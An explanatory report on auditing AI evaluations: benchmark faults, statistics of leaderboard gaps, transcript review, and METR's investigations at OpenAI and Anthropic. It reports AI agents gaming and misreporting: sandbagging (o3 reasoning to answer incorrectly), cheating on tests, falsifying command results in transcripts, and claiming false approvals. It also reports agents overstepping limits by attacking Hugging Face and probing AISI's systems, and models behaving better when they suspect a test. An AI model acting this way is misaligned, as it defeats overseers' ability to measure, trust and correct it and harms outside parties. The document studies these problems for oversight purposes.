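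Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, and compared each answer with the official record. They couldn't compare any answers on one test because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the same recipe picked different examples. On another test, the official record contained empty answers from the model Pythia, all scored as zero, while the local rerun produced real answers and a low but non-zero score. A single average would have hidden both problems. The shared format helped the researchers find them, but it can't recover settings that nobody recorded.

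Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can re-analyse saved answers but can't produce new ones, whatever format the evaluation was published in. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still in use, but nobody has filled it in. Downloadable models are safer, although a host may change how it runs them. If a model can't be downloaded, its developer could keep the tested version available to auditors after customers stop using it. If it won't, it should at least save the answers.

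### When the benchmark itself is wrong

An exact rerun of a faulty test gives the same faulty score. Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI-assisted checks and deliberate attempts to cheat it, yet within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports. Buchanan and colleagues audited the benchmark using these reports, records of earlier runs and reviews by AI models, and found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. The benchmark's maintainers made the final decisions on repairs.

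In 57% of the faulty tasks, the scoring didn't match the instructions. One task failed any agent that altered a database file by a single byte, which the instructions had never forbidden. Another 43% had broken after release because they depended on websites or software packages that later changed. In 29%, the computer's resources were too tight for even a correct solution to run reliably. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

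OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for the flawed SWE-bench Verified. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the test's 731 public tasks broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

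The best models had by then reached 80.3% on those tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken ones. Models probably earned some of those points through lax tests, which pass incomplete work. On other broken tasks, they may have guessed the unstated requirements or remembered them from training.

In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. Its later audit found errors in 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed 12.

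How much errors in a benchmark matter depends on the claim, as it did with the hockey stick. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench, the two rankings correlated at 0.958 and no agent moved more than three places. The FrontierMath repairs also raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. So a claim that one model was far ahead of another was probably still right, but a claim about the share of problems a model could solve was not.

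Terminal-Bench's maintainers now expect to keep finding faults, and they number versions by how each change affects old results. A new first digit means everyone has to run the test again, a new second digit means old runs need only rescoring, and a new third digit does not affect scores. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, so it required new runs. Rescoring is much cheaper than rerunning, but it is possible only if someone has kept the agents' output.

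### Public tasks leak, secret tasks hide mistakes

Publishing the tasks lets anyone rerun a test, but the tasks and their answers can then end up in a model's training data. A model may also find an answer online during the test. Researchers call both problems contamination, and both make the score overstate what the model can do on new tasks.

Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and keeps the rest private. It has also published the full prompt, the million-token limit and the version of each software package. Outsiders can see how the test works, but they can't rerun the evaluations behind the scores that people quote. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

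Secrecy also lets fewer people spot mistakes. Terminal-Bench's users could read its tasks, and they reported dozens of defects within months. Outsiders could inspect only a small sample of FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch AI underestimated the number of errors by a wide margin. An evaluator could publish its secret tasks when it stops using them, so that outsiders could at least check old results.

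Other evaluators keep the tasks public and try to prevent the answers from leaking. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran two public coding tests after removing the projects' version history, where an agent might look up the original fix, and blocking network access except to approved software sources. These measures stop an agent from finding the answer during the test, but they don't change what the model learned in training. Some benchmarks continually add new problems for that reason, which makes scores hard to compare from year to year.

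Epoch AI has built a test from problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all unsolved when it chose them, so there were no answers to leak. A model can try each problem only once, and the attempt may cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours. When Epoch AI publishes a solution as a Lean proof, outsiders can check it by computer instead of trusting Epoch AI's scoring. Solutions to the 17 problems solved so far could now enter training data, so the date of each solution matters. As of late October 2026, every model Epoch AI had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than any of the solutions. The approach works well for mathematics, but it would be hard to use in a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice.

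### Is a four-point lead real?

Suppose an outsider has everything in the table above and reruns a test of 200 tasks. Model A solves 60% of them and model B solves 56%. The 200 tasks are only a sample of the work the test represents, and another 200 would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error of A's score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

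√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points, which is larger than the 4-point lead itself. But the results aren't independent, because both models attempted the same tasks and an easy task is easy for both. Suppose the task-by-task results look like this:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 50% | 10% |
| A fails | 6% | 34% |

The tasks that both models solve, or both fail, contribute nothing to the gap. All of it comes from the 10% that only A solves and the 6% that only B solves. The standard error of the paired difference is

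√((0.10 + 0.06 − 0.04²) / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. That is a big improvement, but the 95% interval still runs from B being 1.5 points ahead to A being 9.5 points ahead. On this evidence nobody can rank the two models. If the same pattern held in a larger test, it would take about 380 tasks to separate them with pairing, and about 1,170 without.

Many leaderboards rank models on gaps like this. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on LessWrong, compared neighbouring entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard and found that in 24 of 25 pairs, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Fifth place and thirteenth place were only 5 points apart. The post treats the 89 tasks as a sample from a wider set of tasks. A reader who cared only about those 89 could be more confident in the order, but most readers want to know how a model will do on their own tasks.

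The paired calculation needs task-by-task results, and evaluators often leave them out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits 16 claims about models that developers had shrunk to make them cheaper to run. Four of the claims could not be assessed because they lacked a sample size or a baseline, or because the key evidence existed only as a chart image. Two of those four are among the most-cited results in the field.

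If an evaluation compared two models on 200 tasks, the missing evidence would be 400 ones and zeros, with a label for each task. The labels don't have to reveal the tasks, so an evaluator can publish these results while keeping the tasks secret.

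## What do transcripts show that scores do not?

From a list of ones and zeros, an outsider can see which tasks a model passed, but not how it passed them or why it failed the others. The model may have passed a task by finding the answer online, or failed one because the task was impossible or because it refused to try. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the transcripts.

### What a full transcript holds

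Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe what a complete record contains. It starts with everything the model received: the task, the rules, the tools and any standing instructions from the developer. It then records a loop that can run for thousands of steps, in which the model reasons, acts (by running a command, say) and gets back a result or an error message. It ends with the final answer, the marking rules and the grader's decision. Several of these researchers work for organisations that make software for reading transcripts, so they have some interest in promoting the practice.

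If a record omits part of the instructions, readers can't tell whether the model broke them. If it omits the marking rules, they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one that the scoring code rejected.

Some public leaderboards, including those for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, now release transcripts. Developers are more guarded about their models' reasoning, the notes a model writes before it acts or answers. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has shown these notes to METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

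A model's reasoning sometimes reveals things that its answers could not. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it might be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and wrote, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another run, its reasoning raised the option of underperforming, but it then answered honestly. That run earns the same score as one in which the option never came up. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR relied partly on an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning in judging that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

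If a model admits to cheating in its reasoning, that is good evidence of what it was doing, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that it did nothing wrong. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it cheated, because it decides for itself how much to write.

### How reading changes a result

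In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the model would have had a time horizon of about 13 hours if every success had counted. People then reviewed the runs and found that the model had cheated in some of them. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR counted only the successes achieved without cheating. If time horizons double every four months, the difference equals more than four months of progress. The lower figure also involves a judgement, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been unavailable.

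Reading transcripts can also raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline version of tau-bench, the simulated-customer test, where agents have to follow a company policy. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy, and the rest had ambiguous instructions or errors in the database or the grading. The researchers measured how often 13 models would get a task right five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones.

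The average model solved 20.8% of all 50 tasks, or 10.4 tasks, and 40% of the 25 tasks without identified faults, or 10 tasks. The faulty half therefore added less than half a task to its score, which means the models almost never solved a faulty task reliably. But Kirgis and colleagues looked for faults only in failed runs, starting with tasks that nearly every model failed, so their correction was almost bound to raise the score. If they had read the successful runs as carefully, they might have found some passes that the models hadn't earned.

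Refusals are another source of false failures. AISI researchers found that they had underestimated models in a cybersecurity test because some models refused outright and others stopped working on the task without explanation. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the model couldn't carry out the attack, which is a dangerous mistake if a determined user can get past the refusal. Reports should count refusals separately. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an outside reproduction of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, marks the runs that refusals blocked, leaves them out of its plots, and makes its transcripts public.

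Broken tasks also seem to provoke cheating. AISI once set a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert, but AISI says the attempt did no damage. The score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure.

### Models that suspect a test

During a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political views, the model wrote, "I think you're testing me", and asked the evaluators to be honest about it. Fortune (2025) took the exchange from the model's system card. A remark like this matters if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

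Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it appeared that a high score could lead the developer to remove the model's abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of runs without the threat. The model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test, so its correct answers are less reassuring than they look.

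Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes a more direct experiment in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. A model's covert misbehaviour increased when his team removed its reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. These results fit the idea that models behave better when they suspect a test, though Hobbhahn says other explanations remain possible.

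In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that models' behaviour also depends on who the user appears to be. Software for AI agents often gives the model the user's e-mail address, and models can identify some people from their writing style. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that some models change their behaviour when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher or to belong to certain AI organisations. With such users, models including Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reported less confidence in their own behaviour, showed less suspicion of potentially harmful requests and reasoned more often.

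The effects of a user's identity varied between models and were small on average, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* They still complicate audits, because auditors are the kind of user a model might recognise. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but that newer ones no longer do. Reading more transcripts from one auditor won't solve this, but auditors can run the same tasks under several identities, including an ordinary customer's, and compare the results, much as Transluce did.

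Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this can't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both real sessions, which show how a model behaves now, and tests, which can put it in situations that haven't come up yet.

### Reading thousands of runs

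*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents evaded monitoring in severe ways in about 2% of them and seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) project did something similar with benchmarks. It had GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts from 48 pairings of a model with a harness, on four benchmarks that included customer service and scientific coding. It then compared how often agents succeeded when GPT-5 had and had not flagged a behaviour, such as an agent checking its own work. The comparison can't show that the behaviour caused the success, because agents may find it easier to check their work on easy tasks. According to Kirgis and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, the project also found web-browsing agents copying answers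 from the benchmark's own dataset online, and customer service agents refunding or charging more than twice the correct amount.

AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. All five models it tested tried to cheat (also reported in Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time. An attempt to cheat doesn't necessarily inflate a score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results.

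In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines a model's rate as the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

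With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others gets a rate of 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario, so it isn't a good reason to prefer one model to the other. Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios, so its high rate can't come from just one or two.

The rates also depend on what counts as cheating. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. Some people would call that carelessness rather than cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't easily judge the borderline cases.

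### How accurate is an AI reader?

Reading thousands of long transcripts by hand takes too long, so evaluators give most of the work to another AI model. The model does better with a series of narrow questions than with a broad one like "did the agent cheat?" For tau-bench, Kirgis and colleagues gave the model a transcript, the company policy and the answer key. The model had to check whether the run had failed, whether the agent had followed the policy, and whether the agent had reasonably followed the customer's instructions. It could attribute a failure to the task only if the agent had followed both, and it had to identify a specific fault, such as an answer key that contradicted the policy. It also had to cite evidence from the transcript.

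The researchers compared the results with their own reading of the 50 tasks, and with an earlier review by a team at Amazon:

| Reader | Tasks flagged as faulty | Flags that were right (precision) | Faulty tasks found (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The AI readers missed very little but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks. The two human teams disagreed about 9 of the 50 tasks, so the reference itself isn't certain. Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks by hand after the models had produced an initial set of flags, which may have inflated the models' measured recall.

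False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 2% of 8,600 sessions, or 172, contain misconduct, and a reader model flags 90% of those sessions but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It will flag about 155 bad sessions and 421 clean ones, so nearly three in four flags will be wrong.

People can remove false alarms by checking each flag, as NIST, the US standards agency, did for every case of successful cheating it reported. But checking flags doesn't find the cases the reader missed. In the example, 17 bad sessions remain among about 8,000 unflagged ones, so someone who read 500 unflagged sessions at random would expect to find only about one bad session.

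AISI took a more practical approach and tested its monitor on cheating that people had already found. The test measures how often the monitor misses the kinds of cheating that people can spot. AISI sensibly treats its published rates as lower bounds.

### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software fault. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their conclusions and is unusually candid about what they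 could not check. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

By the end of the first visit, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. On the second visit, METR tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and METR found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the attack activity.

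For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, which came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR already had some of them. This time METR traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection, though not always to the exact step.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR back, and nothing suggests that it chose the first set to mislead. But METR's findings changed a lot with the wider set. For example, it learned that some agents had falsified the command results shown in their transcripts, affecting at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it found them partly because it had added a search for tampering. Still, auditors now have to consider that a transcript may be false in places, even if the developer hands it over unaltered.

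Reading the transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had AI readers examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. They tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have several motives, but the main one was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

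The agents' beliefs help explain this. Many had impossible tasks and had already worked out which answer would pass. But they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they got by cheating, so they tried to work out how to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

The counts are rough because METR had no time to check the tags carefully, and an agent with either motive could use another agent's records. The evidence that the agents knew they were out of bounds is better. One noted that attacking outside systems was not part of its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the whole collection found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

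METR had to rely on AI readers because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model's summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they described. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A second reader from another developer would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have wanted to show it the raw reasoning.

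METR could infer what many agents were trying to do, but not how training had made them willing to do it. The agreed scope excluded that question, as well as whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also couldn't run experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The public can check even less, since OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim snippets of reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100.

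### How much should developers release?

There are good reasons not to publish every transcript, but each applies only to some of them. A transcript of a successful cyberattack can teach a reader how to carry one out, while one from an airline booking test is harmless. Privacy is a concern only when the sessions involve real users rather than simulated customers. Publishing transcripts also reveals a test's questions, which matters only if the test is secret and still in use.

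Trade secrets are a harder problem because they are often in the model's reasoning, which a competitor might use to train its own model. Kirgis and colleagues think anonymisation and controlled access can address all these concerns. Anonymisation probably works for privacy, but removing trade secrets from the reasoning can also remove the evidence.

Developers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

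| What outsiders get | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of runs | Estimating how common a behaviour is | Rare behaviour |
| All failures | Checking a claim that a model can't do something | Passes earned by cheating |
| All passes on the hardest tasks | Checking a claim that a model can do something | Refusals and impossible tasks |
| Everything, under supervision | Checking almost any claim about the runs | Little, but the public has to trust the auditor |

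The size of a random sample determines what it can rule out. If a model cheats in 2% of runs, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no cheating (0.98¹⁰⁰). With 300 runs, the chance is well under 1%. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n runs contains no cheating, the true rate is probably below 3/n.

This calculation fails if the developer picks the sample. Suppose a developer publishes 100 clean transcripts from 10,000 runs. It could do this whether its model never cheated or cheated in all the other 9,900, so the transcripts don't help a reader tell which happened. A selection can mislead even if the developer is honest, as OpenAI's first 285 transcripts showed. A published run in which the model cheats is more informative, because it proves that cheating happens, though not how often.

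A developer can let outsiders choose the sample without showing them everything. It first publishes a numbered list of all its runs, with a digital fingerprint of each transcript (a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text). An outsider then draws numbers at random, and the developer releases the matching transcripts, with any hazardous passages removed and the removals marked. Auditors need the list for the same reason that CRU's critics needed its station list.

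A developer could still leave runs off the list. METR caught the gap in its first set of transcripts by comparing them with a second record, the message board. In an ordinary evaluation, billing records or computer usage logs could serve as the second record.

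## How far can an audit be trusted when its evidence is confidential?

A confidential audit deserves about as much trust as the auditor, because outsiders can't check the evidence. For its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR saw internal data that companies almost never show outsiders. Anthropic then removed most of the best evidence from the published report. The remaining evidence gives decent support to the claim that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, but readers have little means of checking how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

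### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors. If each model helps build the next one sooner, a company's systems could improve faster than anyone can test them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

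*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Midway through the audit, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But a company that can drop part of an audit after it has begun could do so to hide one. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

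### How solid is "twice as fast"?

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The team added that it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report several results from it:

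| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which produces the range in the second row. METR said most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects the uncertainty. METR suggested that the 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

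METR listed an unusually slow baseline among the ways its estimate could be too high. Suppose Anthropic usually gained 12 points a year but gained only 10 a year in the baseline period. If it then gained 19 points in a year, the measured speed-up would be 1.9 times, although the company was moving only about 1.6 times as fast as usual.

METR's estimate of AI's contribution is even less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

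In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This can be consistent with a doubling, and Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and training compute is the other. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If their labour and that computing power matter equally, then

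speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

and labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. So the two numbers can both be right. This is weak confirmation, though, because the square magnifies any error in the assumptions, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR itself called the polls very loose evidence.

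### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report without METR's agreement, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. At the top of its report, METR wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

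These terms are much better than METR's early ones. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots and should not count as audits, partly because non-disclosure agreements covered everything and METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

A reader of the November report can check some parts of it and has to take others on trust:

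| METR's conclusion | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has sped up | Benchmark scores of released models | Scores of unreleased models |
| AI is the main cause now | Comments and polls from staff | Most of METR's reasons |
| No clear bottleneck will stop it soon | The conclusion itself | The analysis of bottlenecks |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased internal models make that argument hard to defend. Outsiders can see those models' scores in METR's graph but can't run the models to reproduce them.

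Anthropic said it aimed its redactions at information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason. This is a good reason to redact some of the material. If METR had published which research methods were working, rivals could have copied them, and the report would have sped up what METR was warning about.

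Auditors can leak secrets as well. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, and it treated both incidents as near misses. These incidents are a reason to limit what an auditor stores, but only a weak reason to remove a summary figure from a finished report.

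METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would also have liked fewer redactions, but thought the report worth having despite them, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

Anthropic alone decided whether each redaction was necessary, which is the weakest part of the arrangement. By contrast, when the University of East Anglia withheld its station data, it had to persuade an independent commissioner that disclosure would do harm, and it failed.

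Readers also can't guess which way the redactions bias the evidence. A company might want to hide evidence of rapid acceleration from regulators, or to convince investors that it is happening. Anthropic had both audiences in 2026. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

How far should the report move someone, then? Suppose a reader thinks, from the public evidence alone, that there is a 50% chance that AI is the main cause of the speed-up, and would raise this to 85% if METR had interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. A reader who is 80% sure that METR did so should end up at

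0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78

or 78%. One who is only 40% sure should end up at 64%. Two reasonable people can therefore take different amounts from the same report, and the table of redactions can't close the gap between them. Seeing the evidence might not close it either, since METR says that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations.

### Two disagreements with the company

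METR has reviewed the section on automated research and development in two of Anthropic's published risk reports. The reviews show what an auditor with private access can catch.

The first, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic's report from February. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research in any field. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Such a mistake matters more in a smaller survey, and with 20 respondents it would move the result by 5 percentage points.

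METR also objected that the argument ignored a middle case, in which AI speeds up research a lot before it can do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. METR could have reviewed this as well.

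The second review concerned the August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes what the public could read at the time. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and AI had sped up research significantly, but the company did not think it had yet doubled the speed.

METR also saw the private version, which expressed less certainty. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With so much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. The public wording was defensible as a statement about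 the central estimate, but it hid how close the company thought it was to the threshold. Only someone who could compare the two versions would have noticed this, which is a strong argument for confidential audits.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

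Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra says the policy requires progress to be twice as fast as the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. METR's doubling is relative to a 19-month period that may have been slow. The ratio would be lower against a faster baseline, so Cotra's conclusion is plausible but less secure than it looks.

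The review's timing limited what it could do. The August report was public by the middle of that month, but METR's review did not appear until early November, almost twelve weeks later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it would have made more progress in those weeks than it used to make in five months.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed assurance levels that differ mainly in how far auditors have to assume that the company is honest.

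| Level | What it assumes about the company | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is largely truthful in what it tells and shows the auditors | Yes, the best current practice |
| 2 | It may be wrong or selective, so auditors use more non-public evidence and rely less on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | It may be trying to deceive them | No |
| 4 | Nothing, because continuous checks would expose deception on any point that matters | No |

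METR's assessment belongs at the first level, with some features of the second. METR saw far more non-public data than a typical outside evaluator and talked to the people who had produced it. But the work had a fixed end date, Anthropic supplied the data and could refuse requests, and METR did not run the unreleased models. If Anthropic had left a model out of the benchmark data, METR might not have known. At OpenAI, METR could test whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with the agents' message board, but it has reported no similar record for checking Anthropic's benchmark scores.

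None of this suggests that Anthropic deceived anyone. Its staff volunteered explanations that made AI's role look smaller, such as hiring, and the private report contained a less comfortable estimate than the public one. A company trying to deceive people would probably have left out or changed both. But that inference depends on judging the company's character, which auditors don't need to do at the higher levels.

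Anthropic took a step toward the second level while METR's assessment was still under way. On 15 October 2026, it announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access to its internal tools, along with company computers and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes this access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk team and reports that the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Evaluators with this access may find things that nobody would have thought to request. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

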